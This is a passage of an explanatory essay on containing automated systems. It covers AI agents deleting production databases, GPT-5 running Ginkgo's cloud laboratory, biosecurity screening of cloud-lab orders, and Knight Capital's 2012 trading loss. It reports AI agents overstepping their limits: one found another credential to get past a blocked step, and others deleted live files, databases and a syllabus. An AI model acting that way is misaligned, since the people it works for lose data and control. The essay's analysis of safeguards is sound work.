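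Amazon's argument shows that a person *could* do the same damage, but not that she would do it as often. In this example, all the numbers are invented:

| Who does the work | Tasks a year | Wrong deletions attempted | Share the permissions allow | Databases lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers with broad access | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 100% | 0.1 |
| Agents with broad access | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 tasks | 100% | 5 |
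| Agents with narrow access | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 tasks | 1% | 0.05 |

With the same access, the agents lose 50 times as many databases as the engineers because they make more mistakes per task and do more tasks. Giving an agent an engineer's permissions is therefore riskier than giving them to the engineer. But the agents with narrow access lose fewer databases than engineers with broad access, even though the agents' judgement hasn't improved.

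### The same model with narrow access

The security principle of *least privilege* is that each credential should have only the permissions its task requires. If PocketOS's token had been limited to changing domains, Railway would have refused the deletion, however badly the model had judged the situation.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have created a token with narrower access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answers that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that the token involved had access to the whole account. He admits that Railway's design didn't make the right choice obvious.

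Crane seems to be wrong about environments but largely right about operations. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't say that they limit what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live site, a token for managing them would have needed access to production and might still have been able to delete the production volume. Railway offers finer permissions through a separate login system, but it designed that system for outside apps.

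Narrow permissions also fail if a broader credential is within reach. PocketOS's agent ran into a credential problem and solved it by finding another token. As at Cline, it is safer to keep production credentials out of the agent's reach. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of operations, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent that finds an old token on disk can still bypass the connection.

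After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour recovery period to deletions through the API. In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway says the incident prompted the change. The change would have helped antjanlaban as well, and it works even when the agent has every permission. It has a small drawback. meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted* describes how the customer saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them.

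With the intended permissions, Kiro's change would have gone to human reviewers, who might have rejected the plan or approved it because recreating an environment is routine. Limiting an agent's access also helps less when its job includes deletion, as it did at DataTalks.Club, because the agent then needs permission to delete something.

### Other deletions by AI agents

Newer models still make these mistakes, though a better model might make fewer. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

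In another case, a software developer told an agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the test folder contained 614 links to the live files. The agent followed the links while cleaning up and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If it is accurate, read-only access to the originals would have enforced the developer's instruction.

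Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a similar accident. William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and returned from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. He recovered them from Dropbox. The article also mentions an agent that reportedly deleted a television show's entire edit in October, weeks before release.

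Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security software, so it benefits from a high count. Judging whether agents are more dangerous than people with the same access would also require knowing how many tasks each completed and how many databases people deleted without making the news.

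## GPT-5 and the Ginkgo cloud laboratory

The agents that deleted databases at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club had far more access than their tasks needed. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, gave GPT-5 much less access when they connected it to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory. The model could decide what went into thousands of small test reactions, but not how the robots carried them out.

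In February 2026, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, described an experiment in *cell-free protein synthesis*, a way to make proteins without growing living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and collect the *lysate*, which contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They mix it with DNA that encodes the protein they want, and with salts, sugars, amino acids and the building blocks of RNA. The best proportions are hard to find by intuition because the ingredients affect one another.

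GPT-5's task was to make a test protein called sfGFP at the lowest possible cost per gram. The protein glows green, so an instrument can measure its brightness to determine how much a reaction has produced.

### From a recipe to a robot

The laboratory runs its reactions in plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each round of the experiment went like this:

1. GPT-5 writes a plate design as structured data, listing 78 recipes and the volume of each ingredient.
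2. A *schema*, which is a set of rules in code for what a valid design must contain, accepts or rejects the file.
3. Software translates an accepted design into a run of Catalyst, the Ginkgo program that controls the instruments.
4. Robots dispense the liquids, incubate the plate for about 20 hours and measure the glow.
5. Software returns the results to GPT-5, which analyses them, writes a notebook entry and designs the next plates.

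Ginkgo's staff wrote the schema with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. The schema checks the plate's layout, its controls and whether there are four copies of each recipe. It also checks whether the laboratory stocks each ingredient and can dispense the requested volume.

Each reaction has a volume of 20 microlitres, less than half a drop of water. The robots add the same 9 microlitres to every reaction: 5 of lysate, 2 of DNA and 2 of a base buffer with salts and amino acids. GPT-5 chooses the ingredients for the other 11. Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo and OpenAI Cell Free Protein Synthesis (CFPS) automation interface* includes a sample design in which sixteen ingredients take up 10.4 microlitres and water fills the remaining 0.6.

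The experiment took six months and had six rounds, numbered from 0:

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started without examples or earlier results |
| Step 1 | 32 | GPT-5 had the results of Step 0 |
| Step 2 | 64 | Staff added ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| Step 3 | 48 | GPT-5 had a computer, the internet, more data and a paper on the best known recipe; staff had improved the DNA and lysate |
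| Step 4 | 62 | Little changed |
| Step 5 | 128 | A model graded GPT-5's reasoning to choose among its designs |

The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 another laboratory had reported for the previous best recipe.

### What people still did

Ginkgo Bioworks's (2026) press release describes a system that "autonomously designed, executed, and learned from" its experiments with minimal human involvement. This fairly describes how GPT-5 chose the recipes, but people did a lot of other work. The paper credits 27 of its authors with making, preparing or loading materials, and another six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that people also chose the problem, the goal and the limits on what GPT-5 could vary.

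Staff also had to make the results reliable enough to learn from. In Step 0, GPT-5 noted in its notebook entries that the typical variation in yield between copies of the same recipe on the same plate was above 40%. Staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted some so the dispenser could measure them more accurately, and changed others to stop solids from forming. The median variation fell to 17%.

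The notebook entries also suggested so many new ingredients that the team asked GPT-5 to rank them. Staff bought the ones they could find for sale, which excluded most of the enzymes. GPT-5 could therefore only recommend new ingredients, because staff had to order them, but it could combine those already on the list without anyone's approval.

People also chose what feedback GPT-5 received. Before Step 3, it received only the protein yields. Incubation sometimes lasted up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, so one recipe could have looked better than another just because its plate had incubated longer. From Step 3, staff also included the actual incubation times, dispensing errors and control results.

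OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls this closed-loop experimentation. The setup would probably not meet Volk and Abolhasani's stricter definition, because people had to load materials and fix problems between runs. It is closer to what they call a semi-closed-loop system.

Finally, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument protocols, which set out which machine adds each liquid, in what order, and how long the plate incubates. Smith and colleagues say they kept this job from GPT-5 so that it would work on the biology instead of writing and debugging robot instructions. The decision also limited the possible damage, because whatever GPT-5 wrote in a plate design, the robots would only put listed ingredients into wells. At the prices in the earlier laboratory's recipe, the ingredients for a full plate cost roughly $13, though the plate itself and the machine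 time cost more.

### Flawed designs that passed the schema

For each round, the team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed validation. Smith and colleagues don't report how many did, but up to half could have failed without leaving the team short of plates.

They report that only two of the 480 plates they ran (0.4%) had fundamental design flaws, and conclude that hallucinations were rare. But they counted these flaws after the schema had removed the invalid designs, so 0.4% is the error rate of GPT-5 and the schema together. GPT-5's own error rate must have been higher.

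On one of the flawed plates, GPT-5 had changed the required 2 microlitres of base buffer to make room for more of its other ingredients. The robots dispense the buffer into every well regardless, which is presumably why the reactions came out too large. With invented numbers, the problem looks like this:

| Ingredient | Volume in the design (microlitres) | Volume in the well (microlitres) |
|---|---|---|
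| Lysate | 5 | 5 |
| DNA | 2 | 2 |
| Base buffer | 0.5 | 2 |
| Other ingredients | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Total | 20 | 21.5 |

The design's total is correct, so checking it wouldn't reveal the mistake. Staff amended the schema to enforce the amount of buffer as well. A schema handles this kind of error well because someone who knows the rule can write it once, and the program will apply it to every later design.

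Joy Jiao of OpenAI gave a slightly different account in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. She said that when GPT-5 got access to new ingredients, it added as many as it could by setting the amount of water to a negative number. In Ginkgo's sample design, for example, 1.5 microlitres of extra ingredients would require −0.9 microlitres of water to keep the total volume the same. According to the article, the technicians noticed and ran the experiment anyway at a slightly larger volume.

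This may well be the same plate. If it is, people noticed the flaw before the run and judged it harmless, but Smith and colleagues write that they discovered both flaws afterwards. If it was a different plate, the count of two is too low.

The other flaw in the paper came from GPT-5's code for converting nanolitres to microlitres, which divided by a million instead of a thousand. As a result, every well contained only glucose and ribose, presumably apart from the lysate, DNA and buffer that the robots always add. Without the building blocks of RNA, the reactions made no protein.

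Both sugars were on the list of permitted ingredients, and the design was in the right form. But a chemist who looked at it would have seen immediately that all 78 recipes were useless. Smith and colleagues don't mention changing the schema after this design, perhaps because a suitable rule is harder to write. A rule that enforces what chemists already know about good recipes can prevent a model from finding a better one. The obvious rule here, requiring every recipe to include the four RNA building blocks that the earlier recipe used, would have stopped the sugar plate. But it would also have rejected the $422 recipe, which replaces one of the four (GMP) with guanine, a simpler chemical.

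A milder rule could send a plate to a person for review if all its recipes are nearly the same or none contains RNA building blocks. This would take little effort and still let GPT-5 try strange recipes one at a time.

To check whether designs that passed the schema also made sense, the team had a second language model criticise and score them in Steps 0 to 2, playing the role of a senior scientist. The best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in Steps 3 and 4, when the team dropped the scoring and picked designs at random. A model might still notice a plate full of sugar, since it is easier to see that no recipe on a plate can work than to predict which one will. But GPT-5 had no computer before Step 3, so the unit error probably dates from Step 3 or later, and no model scored the designs in Steps 3 and 4.

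In most cases the experiment itself showed whether a recipe made sense. A bad one produced little protein, and GPT-5 received that result before the next round. This is reasonable when a mistake wastes one cheap plate, and it explains why the team could accept a gate that mainly checked form. The schema's rules test whether the laboratory can run an experiment and do not screen requests for danger.

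### How much of the saving came from GPT-5

The $698 and $422 prices come from different sources, so the price didn't fall from one to the other during the six rounds. The $698 comes from a recipe that Olsen and colleagues published from Michael Jewett's laboratory. Smith and colleagues compared their results with the published figures rather than with a run of that recipe at Ginkgo. The $422 comes from reactions in small tubes, which staff tested by hand because tubes let in more oxygen and yield more protein than the plates GPT-5 was designing for.

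The published figures also make it possible to work out roughly where the saving came from:

| Per litre of reaction | Olsen and colleagues' recipe | GPT-5's cheapest recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of lysate and DNA | $1,532 | $1,204 |
| Cost of other ingredients | $144 | $79 |
| Total cost | $1,676 | $1,283 |
| Protein produced | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

A litre of the new mixture costs $393 less, and $328 of that comes from using less lysate and DNA. The older recipe was 30% lysate, while Ginkgo's standard reactions were 25% lysate and contained about 40% less DNA. The robots put these smaller amounts into every well, so most of the saving per litre seems to come from a setting in the laboratory's workflow and not from GPT-5's choices. GPT-5 still deserves some credit, because its recipes had to work with less of the expensive ingredients.

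The rest of the improvement comes from the higher yield, and it is hard to tell what caused it. The largest jump came in Step 3, when GPT-5 got a computer, the internet and a preprint of Olsen and colleagues' paper, and the reactions also got better DNA and lysate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* makes the same criticism. Rerunning the Step 2 recipes with the new lysate would have helped separate the effects.

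Buntz reports that Jewett told Nature the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own, and that it is hard to know how much his published work helped. But before it had the preprint, GPT-5 had suggested replacing one expensive group of ingredients with the cheaper building blocks that were central to Jewett's recipe. This is the best evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful chemical knowledge, but the paper doesn't compare it with a conventional optimisation program that had the same number of plates. The GPT-5 project tested more than 29,000 recipes, compared with 1,231 by Olsen and colleagues, and a much simpler method might also have found something better with that many attempts.

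The paper gives two sizes for the experiment, 480 plates and 29,527 recipes in one place and over 580 plates and 36,000 recipes in another, and doesn't explain the difference. Across the six rounds, the plates add up to 480, but the recipes add up to only 28,008. OpenAI's announcement uses the larger totals. The extra hundred plates might include repeat tests or plates that people designed. They would hardly change the error rate if they had no flaws, but the paper doesn't say whether anyone checked.

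All these savings are for one protein. When the team used one of its best recipes to make twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected six of them and another detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that the results may not carry over to other proteins or other cell-free systems.

Everyone who wrote the paper works or used to work for Ginkgo or OpenAI, which funded the study. Ginkgo sells the resulting mixture and access to its laboratory. As of June 2026, the paper had not gone through peer review, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026). Jewett, who held the previous record, has less reason to exaggerate, and he told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

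### Coscientist and newer laboratories

Models had controlled laboratory equipment before. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), which Smith and colleagues cite, describes Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4. Coscientist planned known chemical reactions, looked up the instructions for a liquid-handling robot and wrote the code to run it, though people moved the plates between machines. It worked on a far smaller scale than the Ginkgo project, but it programmed the equipment itself, a job that Ginkgo's staff later kept.

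Some newer projects again let the model write the control code. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune on 27 August that Anthropic had released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate physical devices. According to Anthropic, an agent can send commands such as "set temperature" directly to an instrument and write scripts that run several instruments together. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

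An agent like this can respond while an experiment is running. At the University of Washington, for example, one watches a DNA-copying reaction and stops it at the right moment, whereas GPT-5 had to wait for the plate to finish. But the agent can also make mistakes that Ginkgo's arrangement ruled out, such as moving a robot arm in the wrong order. Each device's description lists the safety limits it will enforce, which should stop some dangerous commands. But these limits apply to single commands, so they don't prevent a sequence of permitted commands that makes no sense. At the drug company Genentech, Claude treated errors caused by foaming protein samples as software bugs until the researchers explained that the problem was physical.

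At Berkeley's A-Lab, robots make and test new materials overnight while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the system emails a graduate student if a rack jams or a sample spills, and she can log in from bed to try to fix it. A wrong interpretation doesn't trigger an alert. In 2023 the laboratory published a paper reporting that it had made dozens of new materials within days, and later corrected it after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

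GPT-5's project was less exposed to this problem because staff had chosen a protein whose yield can be measured directly by comparing its brightness with that of known samples. Other researchers doubt that such laboratories will be as useful where there is no clear measure of progress, according to Briefly's *Automated robot 'scientists' spark debate over the future of lab work*.

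## Checking cloud-laboratory requests for danger

The schema that checked GPT-5's plate designs tested whether Ginkgo's robots could carry them out. A cloud laboratory that takes work from outside customers has two more things to find out: whether the experiment could hurt people or damage equipment on site, and whether someone could misuse what it produces. A request can pass one of these checks and fail another, as three invented examples show:

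| Request | Can the instruments run it? | Is it safe on site? | Could someone misuse the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 200 microlitres into a well that holds 100 | No | A spill at worst | No |
| Heat a flammable solvent in an open plate | Yes | No | No |
| Prepare a toxin used in medicine, in suitable containment | Yes | Yes | It depends on who receives it |

A laboratory can determine whether a request is feasible and safe to run on site by studying the request and its own equipment. To judge the risk of misuse, it also has to know something about the customer.

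### Instruments and on-site hazards

Laboratories have reason to automate feasibility checks, since failed runs waste their time. Ginkgo Bioworks now lets customers describe a protocol in ordinary language, and an AI agent called EstiMate tells them whether the company's fleet of over 70 instruments can run it and at what price. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a gate that simulates a run and catches mistakes in positions and volumes before the robots start. The paper leaves biosecurity screening as a future extension, so a protocol could pass the gate without anyone checking its purpose.

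On-site hazards are harder to catch in a cloud laboratory because the customer is somewhere else. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* gives the example of faulty AI-written code that causes materials to be mislabelled or misloaded, so that they react to form something noxious. In an ordinary laboratory, a chemist standing nearby might stop the run. *Safe-SDL* (2026) recommends building some of the chemist's caution into the software, for example by making robots decontaminate between operations and clean more thoroughly whenever a sensor detects contamination. The paper also reports that Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the main commercial providers, checks commands against authorised experiment definitions. This should stop unknown commands, though a harmful experiment could consist entirely of authorised ones.

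Smith, Hanke and colleagues warn in *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (2026) that a unit error could lead an automated laboratory to make a dangerous quantity of a toxin it had good reason to handle. GPT-5 made a unit error at Ginkgo, but it only wasted a plate. A fixed limit on quantities, written in code, as Ginkgo's schema is, would probably stop most such errors.

### What laboratories ask of a customer

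*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how customers usually order experiments. A customer creates a profile with personal information, a commercial or academic affiliation and payment details, then plans the experiment in the provider's software. Customers may send in their own samples and can often adjust the experiment while it runs. Brockmann and colleagues doubt that current screening would deter a motivated person who can conceal their identity and purpose.

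Smith, Hanke and colleagues interviewed 21 people in late 2025, five of whom ran or worked in automated laboratories. The operators said they don't sequence the materials customers send in (read the DNA to confirm what a sample contains), though some organisations may do so voluntarily. But many facilities have staff who monitor protocols and equipment and would probably notice an unfamiliar kind of experiment.

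*No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also describes a good deal of contact between customers and staff. A customer has to adapt a new protocol to the provider's instruments and programming language before it can run. The provider's staff help with this and will ask what the experiment is for.

A person usually sees a new protocol before its first run, but their job is to make it work, and they ask about its purpose only incidentally. They presumably see less once the protocol is established and the customer changes only the contents, as GPT-5 did. As software takes over the setup, requests will get less scrutiny unless the laboratory replaces this informal check with a deliberate one.

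### The example of DNA sellers

Companies that make DNA to order faced this problem earlier. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), an industry consortium in 2009 and the US health department in 2010 began recommending that sellers verify their customers and screen the sequences ordered. One seller, Elegen, states in *Biosecurity Screening* that it assesses every sequence by automated analysis and manual review, and verifies that each customer is a legitimate researcher.

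Some sellers contact a customer's local biosafety authority to ask whether the customer may work with a particular organism. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, a program that would automate this check. A biosafety officer approves a researcher's access in advance, and the researcher attaches a one-time token to her order as proof.

The research institute RAND wants cloud laboratories to adopt similar practices. According to Smith, Hanke and colleagues, a 2024 RAND commentary by Lee and Del Castello proposed a Cloud Laboratory Security Consortium, whose members would share screening, data, and standards for verifying customers. RAND's 2025 study, *Documenting Cloud Labs and Examining How Remotely Operated Automated Laboratories Could Enable Bad Actors*, identified 15 cloud-laboratory organisations in five countries. It also analysed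 how people seeking chemical or biological weapons could exploit such laboratories, including those that do only legitimate research.

Other proposals focus more on the customer than on the order. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological design will do, so inspecting the content of orders will always miss some threats. It proposes a system adapted from anti-money-laundering rules, in which research institutions would vouch for their scientists and monitoring would look for behaviour that doesn't fit the declared research. Sequence screening would continue alongside these checks.

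Smith, Hanke and colleagues would instead base the checks on what an attacker with full control of a laboratory could make there, even if the laboratory normally handles nothing dangerous. A laboratory with no equipment for making or altering organisms or genetic material would need no extra checks. One with such equipment would have to verify identities and screen sequences. One that could produce a pathogen would also have to screen whole protocols, sequence all incoming material and undergo outside audits. This seems the right basis for sorting laboratories, since Cline's issue workflow also looked harmless when judged only by its normal job. But nobody has yet measured what these laboratories could make.

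### Why intent is hard to judge

Dangerous DNA sequences are often distinctive, but experts told Smith, Hanke and colleagues that most intermediate steps in harmful laboratory work look like standard operations. Robots measure, mix and heat liquids in much the same way whatever the purpose, so checking one step at a time reveals little about whether the work is dangerous. Gault, who built a small screening prototype at a hackathon, wants software to examine the whole protocol, including the history of the materials and what happens to the waste.

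Even that fails if a customer divides the protocol among several laboratories, each of which sees only a plausible fragment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that split orders can already get around DNA sellers' safeguards, and recommends that sellers link related orders. For cloud laboratories, Smith, Hanke and colleagues doubt that voluntary cooperation would be enough and would like national authorities to help share information. They admit that their own tiers don't prevent split orders, because every laboratory in the chain could be in a low tier.

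Sharing information also has a drawback, since a drug company won't want competitors to learn what it is testing. SecureDNA can compare a DNA sequence with a list of hazards without revealing either. Doing the same for protocols would probably be harder, because there is no agreed list of dangerous ones and most of their steps are harmless.

Honest customers also split their work between laboratories, for instance because one lacks an instrument, so any screen will produce false alarms. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 requests a year, two of them malicious, and its software flags one of those two and 1% of the rest. Reviewers then get about 101 flags, one of them real. At an hour each, one person could check them all in less than three weeks, which is manageable for a laboratory. But if AI agents increase the number of harmless requests a hundredfold, the same software produces about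 10,000 flags a year, enough to occupy five or six people full time. Still only one would be real, and the reviewers might well start approving requests out of habit, as many users of Claude Code seem to.

### How much materials, cost and manual work limit misuse

The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that people overestimate the present danger. Its author counts only a handful of commercial cloud laboratories and says that most of RAND's 15 organisations run internal platforms that outsiders can't use. Contracts with Emerald reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Automation is also best at running one protocol many times, while the most worrying work tends to be custom. The author is more concerned about contract research organisations, where people do the experiments for the customer, but still supports screening cloud-laboratory requests.

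Brockmann and colleagues point out that a cloud laboratory could help only with developing and testing a weapon. Anyone building one would still need materials, money, practical knowledge and a way to produce and spread the agent. But they take seriously the possibility that a covert state programme would place its orders through a respectable university.

Most of the operators and biosecurity experts in the Johns Hopkins-led interviews didn't believe that current automated laboratories could produce pathogens without extensive work by on-site staff. This is informed opinion, not a test result. The high price deters paying customers but not a dishonest employee or a hacker, who would use equipment that someone else had paid for.

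The sceptics are probably right about today's laboratories, but providers are trying to reduce both the manual work and the conversations with staff, which are two of their reasons. Cloud laboratories could arguably also improve security, because authorities could oversee a few well-monitored facilities more easily than many small manual ones.

### The law in late 2026

The United States has no single law on laboratory biosecurity. Smith, Hanke and colleagues list binding federal rules on worker safety, the environment and exports that apply depending on a laboratory's work. Separate regulations cover certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. But the biosecurity rules depend on what a laboratory knowingly handles, so a laboratory with advanced equipment but no regulated material falls outside them. None of the federal regulations the researchers surveyed requires an automated laboratory to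 sequence customers' samples.

The Biden administration's framework for screening DNA orders defines cloud laboratories, but its subject is the sale of DNA. Even for DNA sellers, AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) was still arguing for screening legislation in February. Congress has also been considering a bill that would increase the number of cloud laboratories. The bill would direct the National Science Foundation to establish a national network of them, according to NSCEB's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026).

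In the European Union, the clearest binding rules are export controls. Brockmann and colleagues explain that a customer may need a licence to send a listed pathogen to a laboratory outside the EU, and a laboratory may need one to send back a product or certain technical data. A "catch-all" clause extends the licence requirement to unlisted items if the exporter knows, or the authorities have said, that the items may be meant for a weapons programme. Instructions for an experiment could in principle count as controlled technology, but probably wouldn't. These rules concern exports, so they wouldn't normally affect a customer who orders from a laboratory in her own country.

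The United Kingdom has comparable controls because it also belongs to the Australia Group, an informal body that coordinates export rules on chemical and biological materials. In 2019, the group's delegates were already discussing how to treat laboratory robots, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* (2019).

*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes the screening of DNA orders as central to biosecurity policy in all three jurisdictions. However, the British government's screening guidance was voluntary when it appeared in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening only in December 2025, in a draft Biotech Act.

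None of the binding rules described here requires a cloud laboratory to work out what a protocol is for, or depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the request. Stockbrokers, by contrast, must by law run automated checks on orders before they reach the market. MedBound Times' *AI automated biological experiments new risks to biology* reports that biological rules don't account for AI-driven automation and that AI rules don't specifically address biology. An identity check still applies to the person or company that holds the account, but they may never have read what their agent submitted.

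*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that a second, independent AI system screen any sequence an agent sends to a cloud laboratory, and concedes that an agent might send its request to unregulated equipment instead. *BioFirewall* (2026) screens an AI's biological plans at the design stage and issues a "passport" to those that pass. It doesn't cover what happens in the laboratory, so a laboratory that accepted the passport would still have to confirm that the protocol it received matched the approved plan.

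## Knight Capital's order router

On 1 August 2012, the order router at Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, traded billions of dollars' worth of shares that no customer had asked for. The router, called SMARS, was conventional software with no AI model. US law already required stockbrokers to run automatic checks on orders at the time.

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

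While processing 212 small customer orders, SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The trades involved more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million on the resulting positions. Its parent company, Knight Capital Group (2012), put the loss at about $440 million the next day and raised the figure to $461.1 million in October, which is why accounts of the accident give both numbers. Knight had been handling about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Two days after the accident, it needed emergency financing to stay in business.

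### Parent orders and child orders

A customer who wants to buy 1,000 shares may not find them all for sale in one place. Brokers call her order a *parent order*. The router receives it and sends smaller *child orders* to exchanges and other trading venues until it has bought all 1,000 shares. If each child order buys 100, the router needs ten of them, and it has to keep count so that it stops after the tenth. In simplified form:

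```
while shares bought < shares the customer ordered:
    send another child order
```

SMARS once had a function called Power Peg that worked like this. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the firm wanted the share counter for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the SMARS code. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked afterwards. It no longer received the count, so it had become this:

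```
repeat without end:
    send another child order
```

The change did no harm for seven years because nothing activated Power Peg.

### The eighth server

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new trading programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that had formerly switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that setting the flag to "yes" would switch on only the new code.

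SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid sequence and never stopped. The orders were valid, but their effect depended on which server received them, much as the effect of `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club depended on which state file was in the folder. If Knight had chosen a new flag, the eighth server would probably have ignored it or rejected the order.

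Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but didn't send this information to SMARS. On average, each of the 212 parent orders led to about 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares. IEEE Spectrum's *New Insights into Knight Capital Trading Snafu* cites a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources said the old software multiplied trades by a thousand. The SEC describes no fixed multiplier, so the totals depended mainly on how long and how fast the loop ran.

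### Ninety-seven e-mails

Knight had a chance to find the fault before it lost any money. From about 8:01 a.m., some customers' orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30.

According to the SEC, staff generally did not review messages of this type, and Knight had not designed them as alerts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey that uses Knight as a precedent, calls them "automated alerts" that "went untreated". This is a bit unfair to the recipients, who had probably learned to ignore a kind of message that rarely mattered. But these messages were unusually helpful, because they named a function that the firm had abandoned nine years earlier and that new code was supposed to have replaced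 by that morning. Staff had 89 minutes to investigate before the market opened.

The e-mails could not stop SMARS. If SMARS had been set to stay disconnected while such errors were arriving, a single error would have prevented the loss, even if no one had read the e-mail. But the setting would sometimes have delayed Knight's opening because of harmless errors.

### Forty-five minutes of live repairs

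Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen when trading opened. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown?* reports that the exchange also contacted Knight within minutes. It quotes David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, who would have found even a minute or two of delay surprising.

Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The staff looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. Bloomberg's sources said the staff searched through "eight sets of software", which may be a garbled reference to the eight servers.

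In one attempted repair, Knight made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, presumably because its staff suspected the newly released software. Power Peg was still on those servers and incoming orders still carried the flag, so they began sending endless child orders too. If Knight spread its orders evenly across all eight servers, the repair exposed eight times as many orders to the fault.

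The SEC doesn't give the time of this repair attempt. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume on the exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third, and that the excess peaked at 9:58. The peak may have come this late because the repair spread the fault, or because Power Peg received more orders as the morning went on.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists automated rollback among the controls that would address the Knight case. But Knight did roll back when it removed the new code, and automation would only have done this sooner. The older version was the dangerous one as long as orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". An automatic rollback would have been safe if it had also cleared the flag, or if someone had disconnected SMARS first. Restoring the previous version is good advice for an online shop with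 a bad timeout setting, but it assumes that version still works under present conditions.

It is not entirely clear how the episode ended. The SEC writes that Knight stopped sending the orders. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal article, based on unnamed sources, which reported that the exchange first called at about 9:35, then several more times before deciding to shut the firm off.

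By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. It had to reverse both sets of positions, and its own trading had moved the prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*.

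### How soon a limit would have stopped the orders

Knight put trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer's order into a holding account called the 33 Account, where the unwanted shares collected. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders, so exceeding the limit did not stop orders.

The limit was a *gross* limit, which means that shares bought and shares sold short add up instead of cancelling out. The calculation is then simple:

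1. The gross position was $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion.
2. Over 45 minutes, this is an average of about $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second.
3. At that pace, the account would pass $2 million in about 0.8 seconds.

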